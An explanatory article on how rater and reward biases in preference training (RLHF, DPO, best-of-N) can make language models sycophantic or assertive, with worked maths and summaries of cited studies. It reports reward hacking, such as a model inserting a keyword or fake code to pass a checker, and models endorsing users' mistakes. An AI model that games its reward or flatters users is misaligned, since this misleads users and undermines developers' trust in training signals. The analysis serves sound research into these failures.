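# How rating and reward incentives bias models trained on human preferences

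## How models are trained on preferences, and what counts as a systematic bias

Preference training tunes a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which was built to continue web text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The method suits tasks such as writing a clear summary or a tactful letter, where most people can choose between two attempts but nobody can write a formula for a good one.

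These judgements come from raters, who may be paid annotators, users who press a thumbs-up button, or AI models used as judges. All of them have leanings, and training can turn a leaning into a habit of the finished model. This raises two questions, and the answers depend on how the training works. Does preference training favour answers that please over answers that are accurate or complete? And if a model does acquire such a tendency, did somebody or something have to aim for it, or is it enough that the rewards favoured it?

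### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks, "Why can astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" They can't, so a good answer has to correct the question's premise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the base policy, from which preference training starts. "Policy" is the field's term for a model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

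The base policy now writes two answers, both correct. Answer A praises the question and then corrects it in a friendly paragraph, while answer B corrects it in one dry sentence. A rater reads both and picks one. Raters often see more than two answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four, which made better use of the time they spent reading each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs.

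These choices train a reward model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer that returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links rewards to choices. It makes the chance that A beats B the logistic function of their reward difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the reward difference that fits is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% win rate gives about 2.2. Adding ten to every reward would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on differences. The InstructGPT team therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own answers.

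A reward model is trained on only a few choices for each of many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), so it learns which features of the text predict the winner. If answers with friendly openings win slightly more often across those prompts, a friendly opening will raise an answer's score even on a subject that no rater saw.

### From a reward to a policy

In the last stage the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers likelier. Left unchecked, this could carry the policy into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy:

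$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the departure. To compute it, take answers from the new policy $\pi$, work out how many times likelier each has become than it was under the base policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The figure is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the base policy seldom wrote. The factor β is the optimisation pressure: a larger β makes departure cheaper. (Many papers, including the one on InstructGPT, use β for the size of the penalty instead, so that a larger β there means less pressure.)

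Suppose the base policy writes only A and B, each half the time, and β is 1. Moving to 60:40 in favour of A raises the average reward by about 0.04 and the divergence penalty by 0.02. Moving to 90:10 instead raises the reward by 0.16 but the penalty by 0.37. The best split is exactly 60:40. In general, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. So when β is 1 and the starting odds are equal, the policy writes A as often as raters chose it. With a larger β, it favours A more strongly than the raters did. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the conditions for this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

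Four methods recur in the literature, and each stands in a different relation to this objective.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), the method behind InstructGPT, approaches the best policy in small steps, sampling answers and raising the probability of those that score well.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to one prompt and credits each with its distance from the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is optional here: Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained with no effective penalty at all.
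- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) rearranges the same objective so that the policy can train straight on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Standard DPO takes every label as true, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.
- **Best-of-N selection** leaves the policy as it is. The base policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top scorer.

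Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If A and B are equally likely on every draw and A scores higher by any margin, best-of-four returns A unless all four draws are B, which means it returns A 94% of the time. Raising N therefore adds optimisation pressure, much as raising β does.

### Preference training in 2026

AI laboratories now combine preference data with other sources of reward. When a program can check the outcome, by comparing a final answer with a key or running code against tests, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call RLVR one of the main methods for improving reasoning. When no program can check the outcome, an AI model can grade the answer, often against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended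 Post-Training* (2026) compares preference-based reward models, which apply broadly but need ratings and can be opaque, with checkable rewards, which are reliable but work only when the outcome can be checked.

The companies' own documents describe different training mixtures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists preference data that the company used during reinforcement learning. Human choices therefore remain part of Anthropic's training, though the proportion is unstated.

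DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has moved further away from human annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with the model being trained, which judges responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

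OpenAI described its method in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to endorse or flatter a user's views at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules of behaviour, and liked by users. The post does not give the weights. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.5's training data includes information from users and human trainers. This could include ratings, but OpenAI does not mention them specifically.

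Some researchers expect preference data to matter less as more training uses rewards that can be checked automatically, which is one of the objections *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists to its own argument. This seems likely for mathematics and code. But no automatic check can show whether advice on a quarrel or a business plan is good, and if an AI judge rates that advice using a rubric, the judge's biases can still pass into the model.

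### Random error and systematic bias

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time. That much disagreement biases the finished model only if the errors tend in the same direction.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in rewards on checkable tasks. An error is random if, given whether the answer is actually correct, the chance of a wrong verdict doesn't depend on the prompt or the wording. It is systematic if that chance depends on either, for example on whether a keyword is present.

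Suppose that slips of attention flip 10% of the ratings at random. Answer A's win rate then falls from 60% to 58%, and the reward difference shrinks from 0.405 to 0.323, but the order of the answers stays the same. With more comparisons, the random scatter around 58% averages out, but the shrinkage remains unless it is corrected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a correction for DPO that requires a known flip rate and breaks down at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

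A systematic error shifts preferences consistently in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers distortions caused by the state raters are in while they judge, considers a shift in preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this shift gives two equally good answers a reward difference of 0.12. With 100 comparisons of the pair, the shift would be indistinguishable from sampling error, because the 95% margin is about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, so a reward model can fit the shift as firmly as a real difference in quality, and more data from the same raters would only make the model more certain of it.

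Adding raters helps if their biases differ from those of the existing raters. AI judges often share the same biases. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that nine frontier models were equivalent to about two independent votes because their errors coincided.

The clearest evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number comes from an arithmetic experiment. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add decimal numbers, using a checker that made deliberate errors. Randomly flipping a moderate share of its verdicts mostly delayed learning. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with invented results,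 and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy could collapse even if false acceptances were rare at first, because training made the model use the chosen word more often.

This experiment is limited evidence about preferences, because arithmetic has an answer key and the researchers planted the errors. Not every systematic error did lasting damage. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned nearly as well as before. The dangerous errors were those that rewarded something the model could easily produce.

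Results with ordinary AI judges are less clear-cut. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with different judges. The model scored 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as judge and 0.37 with the open model GPT oss 20B, even though GPT oss 20B agreed better with the reference judges. The judge's accuracy alone evidently did not determine the result, but the study did not establish which errors were responsible.

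*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some inconsistencies among raters depend on how the prompt is framed and the type of content, so pooling ratings may not remove them. It concedes that statistical models with a term for each annotator might account for part of this pattern, and that the effect on finished models could be negligible. Measurement is needed to determine how much bias real preference data contain.

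### Biased by what standard, and where

A bias is an error relative to some standard for a good answer. A 60% preference for answer A, the warmer one, is legitimate if the developer counts warmth as part of a good answer, but it partly reflects a bias if the developer wants only accuracy and concision. Gupta and Joshi observe that even on checkable tasks, someone has to decide whether a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as right.

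The standard for judging responses can change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A model tuned on the first set of ratings could look biased by the second standard even if no rater made a mistake.

A bias can appear in the ratings, the reward model or the outputs, and its presence at one stage does not guarantee its presence at the next. In the ratings, it is a win rate that quality does not explain, for instance when friendly answers beat equally good dry ones. In the reward model, it is a reward tilt, which is the difference in average reward between answers that have a feature and answers that lack it. In the outputs, it is a feature that the policy produces too often. A reward model can fail to learn a bias in the ratings, or it can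 reward a feature that no rater cared about but that happened to be common in the preferred answers. A tilted reward changes little if the base policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there are few alternatives to select. The outputs may also have been biased before any rater compared two answers, because of the web text or the contractors' demonstrations. Attributing a bias in the outputs to raters therefore requires evidence from the ratings and a comparison with the base policy.

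### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. In preference training, ratings stand in for quality, and the reward model's score stands in for ratings. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward through a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. This doesn't require a plan. The arithmetic model wrote "Certainly" because answers with the word scored higher, and training made those answers more likely.

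Spelling out the grading criteria does not eliminate the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when a stronger grader was used. This shows that the rubric score had diverged from at least one other judgment of quality. It does not prove that the answers got worse, because the judgments made without a rubric are also proxies for quality.

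In preference training, better reward modelling or more comparisons narrows the gap between the reward model's score and human ratings. The gap between ratings and quality remains and needs a different remedy. Shapira and colleagues isolate this second gap by assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, so any remaining bias in the reward comes from the raters' preferences.

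## What raters' judgements measure besides quality

A rating is a measurement, and it can respond to things other than the quality it is meant to capture. The Bradley-Terry formula makes room for this if the reward difference between two answers has two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $q$ is an answer's quality by the developer's standard, $x$ is some other feature (such as how confident the answer sounds), and $b$ is the weight raters give that feature. A reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, so it learns the sum of the two parts. To estimate $b$, a researcher has to know the quality of both answers, or hold quality equal while changing $x$.

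### The conditions raters work under

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to read a prompt and two answers and to score each answer from 1 to 5. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than 83 seconds, and some of the prompts contained a whole news article. A separate group got £0.60 a pair to look for specific errors. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but by the same calculation they had less than three minutes to look for at least seven kinds of error in each of two answers.

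Raters paid a flat rate per task earn less per hour if they stop to look up a date. They can judge tone and fluency at a glance, but they can spot a wrong date only if they already know the right one or look it up. Even attentive raters can therefore miss factual errors. In one study that included answers to a different prompt as an attention check, raters scored them lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time.

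Written guidelines also determine what a rating measures. Suppose a user asks for a short history of a local bridge. One answer is full and well organised but gets the opening date wrong, and the other is accurate but leaves out half the history. Raters following InstructGPT's training guidelines, which prioritised helpfulness, would favour the fuller answer, while raters following its evaluation guidelines, which prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, would favour the accurate one. A rater could notice the same strengths and faults under both sets of guidelines and still give opposite labels, and the label alone wouldn't show which set the rater had followed.

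Vague guidelines leave raters to decide which qualities matter most. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading consistently. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave overall scores to use their own judgement, and asked them "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?" This question measures satisfaction, which may not track accuracy. When raters were asked to look for errors first, their overall scores correlated more closely with the errors. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons from the history of machine translation, warns that collecting preferences without clear guidance adds systematic errors as well as noise.

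When a rater must choose between two equally good answers, $q_A - q_B$ is zero, and whatever else the rater happens to notice decides the choice. If both answers accept a false premise, such as the one about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon, the rater still has to reward one of them, and the comparison does not record that both were wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends an "unsure" button, which would help. Survey researchers have long known that adding a "don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people who lack an opinion will give one if they have to.

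### Confident wording hides errors

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of answers by giving five language models hidden instructions to write in a hesitant, assertive, simple or complex way. They also collected answers with no style instruction. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 answers for errors. Because a change of style might change the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 of these answers themselves.

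The figures below give the percentage of answers in which each group marked an error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the prompt: crowdworkers | Misstated the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
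| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in hesitant answers, but at only about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The assertive answers therefore appeared to be the most accurate of the five groups by the crowdworkers' count, although the researchers found them about twice as likely as the hesitant ones to contain a factual error. Part of that difference is real, since hesitant answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

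Complexity had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, but they missed much of the repetition in complex ones, flagging it in 3.2% of them while the researchers flagged it in 15.2%.

The reference figures are the weak point. Three hundred answers across five styles is about 60 per style, so the gap between 24.6% and 12.5% is the difference between roughly 14 answers and 6. The researchers also made these judgements themselves and concede that they are not strictly unbiased. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger than the gaps between styles, so I expect it is more likely to hold in a larger sample than the exact ranking of styles.

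Confident answers also got better overall scores. Overall quality correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. This doesn't show that sounding assertive raised the scores, because a good answer may sound assured for good reason. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The estimate relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, so the penalty for factual errors may have been small partly because people missed them, as well as because they didn't mind them.

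Whether the finished model becomes more assertive is less certain. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the models differ in size and training data as well as training method, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Familiar wording wins ties

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose familiarity as another candidate for $x$. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. The researchers call the resulting preference for conventional text "typicality bias". They measure an answer's typicality by the logarithm of the probability that a base model, trained only to continue text, assigns to it.

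The HelpSteer dataset has separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, so answers of roughly equal quality can be compared. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

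However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. Clear, relevant prose may be more probable under a base model, and raters should reward it. The estimate could therefore reflect both a bias towards familiar text and a justified preference for good writing.

If the bias is real, training shifts probability towards the responses the base policy already favours. Since the best policy weights base probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$, a reward that includes α times the logarithm of the base probability raises that probability to the power $1 + \alpha\beta$. If the base policy writes two equally good jokes 80% and 20% of the time, then with α at 0.5 and β at 1, the split becomes 89% and 11%. *Verbalized Sampling* presents this as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few stock answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that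 supervised fine-tuning can also increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Unstable and strained raters

Some ratings may measure hardly anything. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and a model offered to help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person had scored identical material at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. They had picked the cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

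Unstable ratings produce a systematic bias only if they shift mostly in one direction. The same paper offers some evidence on this from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from their wording. For two prompts about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the shifts cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove that gap, although some raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" in one prompt and suppressing automatic shutdown in the other.

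In the paper's best-known result, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Raters more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so removing the less consistent raters makes the panel stricter. In an appendix's simulation of five-rater panels, panels of consistent raters gave a different majority label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11.

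The raters in this study scored individual prompts rather than choosing between two answers. A rater counted as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within one theme, such as privacy, relative to their scores in general. But the prompts within a theme differ, so the scores of a rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones will also vary more. The higher scores of the "consistent" raters therefore don't show that they were more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

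Stress may also influence ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who work for long periods under strain, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. As a hypothetical example, if strain affected a fifth of the ratings and raised the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points, the preference across the whole dataset would rise by three points. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the paper offers a framework for audits but no data. A company with the right records could check whether a rater's preference for validating answers rises with exposure to distressing material, after allowing for changes in topics, models and rubrics. If the preference stayed stable, that would count against the idea.

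### Paid annotators, users and AI judges

The three main kinds of rater work under different conditions, so their judgements are open to different errors.

| Rater | What the rater sees | What shapes the judgement | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Two or more answers, often to someone else's prompt | Pay per task, guidelines and quality checks | Missing facts that take time to check; trusting a confident tone |
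| User pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button | Usually one answer, to the user's own prompt | Whether the answer seems to meet the need | Judging before the advice has been tried; trusting a confident tone |
| AI judge | The text, often with a rubric or a reference answer | The judge's own training and its instructions | Repeating errors common to similar models |

Users know their own needs better than any annotator, but they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to spot a mistake. Users who click to rate a response may also differ from the many who don't. When a company uses these clicks as reward, as OpenAI has done, it measures the immediate reactions of the people who chose to respond.

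AI judges can share errors, even though they don't tire or work for piece rates and can follow a long rubric. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models labelling text agreed more with each other than with human annotators, by more than random variation could explain. Choosing the model that scored best against human labels didn't reliably reduce the bias.

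Not all AI judges are biased in the same direction, though. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some models undercount harmful content and others overcount it. Zephyr, an open model, failed to flag about 73% of offensive examples and wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless ones. A panel of judges with opposite biases could do better than any one of them, but only if someone has first measured the direction of each judge's bias.

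An AI judge and a reward model can also interpret the guidelines in a similar way. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label a public dataset of human choices about helpful and harmless answers. Where a reward model had matched the human choice both before and after training on that dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans 86% of the time. Where the reward model had gone against the human choice both times, the figure was only 34%. The researchers infer that the two models interpret helpfulness and harmlessness in a similar way that sometimes differs from the human one. Mistakes in the human labels would produce the same pattern, so the agreement between the models doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to noise in the dataset.

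### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Suppose two raters judge independently, and each picks answer A over answer B with probability $p$. They agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If A and B are equally good and the raters have no bias, $p$ is 0.5 and they agree half the time. If the answers are equally good but both raters are biased towards A's confident tone, and this raises $p$ to 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. They would also agree 82% of the time if they had no bias and A were better by enough to win nine choices in ten, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish a shared bias from a difference in quality.

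Raters can agree about factual errors and still miss many of them, because two raters who overlook the same error count as agreeing. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. In the second, for answers with no style instruction, the researchers found factual errors nearly five times as often as the crowdworkers did.

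Quality control based on agreement can make the ratings worse. A rater who looks up a bridge's opening date will sometimes vote against a majority that hasn't. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with the majority, this careful rater may be among the first removed.

To detect a bias that raters share, researchers need a reference outside the group. This could be an answer key, an expert with enough time to check, or a pair of answers that differ only in the suspected feature. Comparing different kinds of rater also helps, provided that they don't all share the bias.

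### When the rater wrote the prompt

Unlike many paid annotators, users write the prompts whose answers they rate. They may therefore reward agreement with the prompt more than an independent rater would, which might be called the author-coupling conjecture. In the formula, if $x$ is how far an answer endorses the view in the prompt, the conjecture is that $b$ is larger for the prompt's author. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, but this finding does not show that writing the prompt strengthens the preference.

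People rating replies to their own prompts may plausibly favour agreement more than outside raters do. Someone who writes, "My business plan is solid, isn't it?" has put effort into the plan and may be hurt by criticism, while a stranger reading the same exchange has nothing to defend. The opposite is also plausible, because the person who wrote the plan will lose money if it fails and so has a reason to want the truth, whereas a stranger paid by the task may simply reward the more pleasant reply.

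A test would need the people who wrote the questions and people who didn't to choose between the same pairs of answers. Participants could write questions that include their own views, some of which would be wrong, on subjects with a known answer. For each question, the researchers would prepare one answer that endorses the view and one that corrects it, matched for length and tone.

Those other people should include some who share the author's view and some who don't. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of authorship from that of belief, since anyone who holds a mistaken view may prefer to see it confirmed. If authors chose the endorsing answer more often than strangers with the same view, authorship would be the likely cause. The conjecture would fail if the two groups chose it equally often, even if both preferred agreement to accuracy. Randomly assigning people to write in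 support of a given view would separate the two effects more cleanly, but it would make them care less.

The study would need about 1,500 independent choices in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 55%. Several choices by one person provide less information than the same number from different people. If the study supported the conjecture, a developer could have independent raters judge a sample of the answers that users had liked, then compare their judgements with the users' to estimate how much of the approval came from agreement.

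## How a small tilt in ratings becomes a habit of the model

Suppose raters choose an answer that endorses a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. A model trained on their choices might endorse such mistakes far less often than that, or far more. Shapira and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, work out what determines the outcome. They write about sycophancy, but their results on training apply to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list or a friendly opening.

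### How training shifts the mix of answers

The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and divides the result by the average weight, $Z$. An answer therefore becomes more common if its weight is above average and rarer if its weight is below.

The same holds for a group of answers. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it, and let $p$ be the share of endorsing answers under the base policy. Training changes that share by

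$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z} \;=\; \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average weight of the correcting ones. The covariance runs over the answers that the base policy writes. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight, which for a yes-or-no feature means that $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

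In the simplest case, all endorsing answers to a prompt have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones. A 60% preference gives a reward difference of 0.405, and $e^{0.405}$ is 1.5, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by 1.5. The new share is

$$\frac{p \cdot 1.5^{\beta}}{p \cdot 1.5^{\beta} + 1 - p}$$

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of endorsing answers, starting from 20% | Share of endorsing answers, starting from 1% |
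|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

The raters' 60% preference is the same in every row. The policy that starts from 20% stays well below 60% at β = 1, exceeds it at β = 5, and endorses the mistake almost every time at β = 10.

The right-hand column shows why a confident base policy resists the tilt. In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. If the base policy corrects this 99 times out of 100, training has very few endorsing answers to reinforce. In the formula, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for a 20% share and about 0.01 for a 1% share. Enough pressure still overcomes this resistance. In this example, a policy that starts at 1% instead of 20% needs about eight more units of β to reach the same share. The same arithmetic implies that, for a given tilt and moderate pressure, sycophancy should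 grow most on questions where the base policy is unsure of the answer.

The condition is simpler under weak pressure. When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so comparing average weights is roughly the same as comparing average rewards. The share then changes by roughly β times $p(1-p)$ times the reward tilt, so a researcher who knows only the sign of the tilt can predict which way behaviour will first move. For the policy that starts from 20%, this approximation gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points at β = 1, while the exact rise is 7.3.

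Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, except that an answer's weight depends on its rank. If a fraction $U$ of the base policy's answers score no higher than a given answer, that answer's weight is $N \cdot U^{N-1}$. When $N$ is large, this weight is negligible for all but the top-scoring answers. In the example with a 20% starting share, best-of-four returns an endorsing answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time. A 51% preference among raters would produce the same figures, because the scores would be in the same order. With real scores, some corrections rank above some endorsements, so the size of the tilt does affect the result.

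### Where the tilt in the reward comes from

A reward model can learn whether raters favor endorsement or correction only from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the mistake and the other corrects it. A comparison between two endorsing answers can only help it rank endorsing answers. Shapira and colleagues define the bias of a set of raters as the log-odds that the endorsing answer wins a mixed pair, averaged over the mixed pairs that the base policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward tilt.

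The tilt is defined using an average over the base policy's own answers, so the same raters can produce a different tilt when they judge a different model. It also measures agreement with the prompt, so balancing a dataset between two sides of a dispute doesn't remove the bias. If raters favour whichever side the user has taken, the model learns to agree with users on both sides.

### Where the simple rule breaks down

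The tilt can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose a user believes that a herbal tea cures insomnia. Nine in ten endorsing answers agree mildly, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth also advises stopping a prescribed medicine, and beats a correction only 1% of the time. Endorsement still wins 54% of mixed pairs. But a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, which pulls the average log-odds down to −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

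That negative average means endorsement would fall only under very weak pressure. Once β passes about 0.1, the exact formula gives an increase, and at β = 1 the share of endorsing answers rises from 20% to 25%. By then training has nearly eliminated the dangerous endorsements, leaving the mild ones that raters like.

A few very high rewards can also reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose every endorsing answer has a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 19 in 20 have a reward of 0, and the other, which is unusually clear and tactful, has a reward of 3. The tilt favours endorsement by 0.85. Starting from 20%, the endorsing share rises to 26% at β = 1 but falls to 8% at β = 2, because the exponential weighting makes the few outstanding corrections outweigh all the other answers. Best-of-N shows the same reversal, with best-of-four returning an endorsing answer 52% of the time and best-of-64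 only 7%. If the outstanding answers were flattering ones, strong pressure would increase sycophancy even where the average reward favoured correction. To predict the effect of heavy training, a developer needs to look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the average.

Raters' choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which an endorsing answer beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the endorsing answer 64% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of endorsement, but the best-fitting rewards are 0.07 higher for correction.

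They also prove a limit on how much a poor fit can reduce the tilt. If every win rate on mixed pairs, actual or predicted, lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predicted rates are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, the tilt is at least the average log-odds minus $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$. For example, with win rates between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60% preference guarantees a positive tilt if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

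No real system meets the theory's assumptions of unlimited data and exact optimisation. Training stops early and adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded on some prompts may spread to others where correction earns more reward. The formulas leave out this spread, which could also happen in reverse.

### Tilts in public reward models

To see how common positive tilts are, Shapira and colleagues used SycophancyEval, a set of test prompts from Sharma and colleagues. Most of its questions have a known answer. The user presses a belief on the model either by suggesting an answer while admitting to being unsure, or by responding to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

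For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On most prompts the reward favoured correcting the user, but on roughly 30–40% the answers supporting the user had the higher average score. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

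These reward models favoured accuracy on most prompts, so they had not learned a general rule that agreement is good. Their failure to do so on a large minority of prompts is still a concern, because corrections should be easiest to favour when a question has a known answer.

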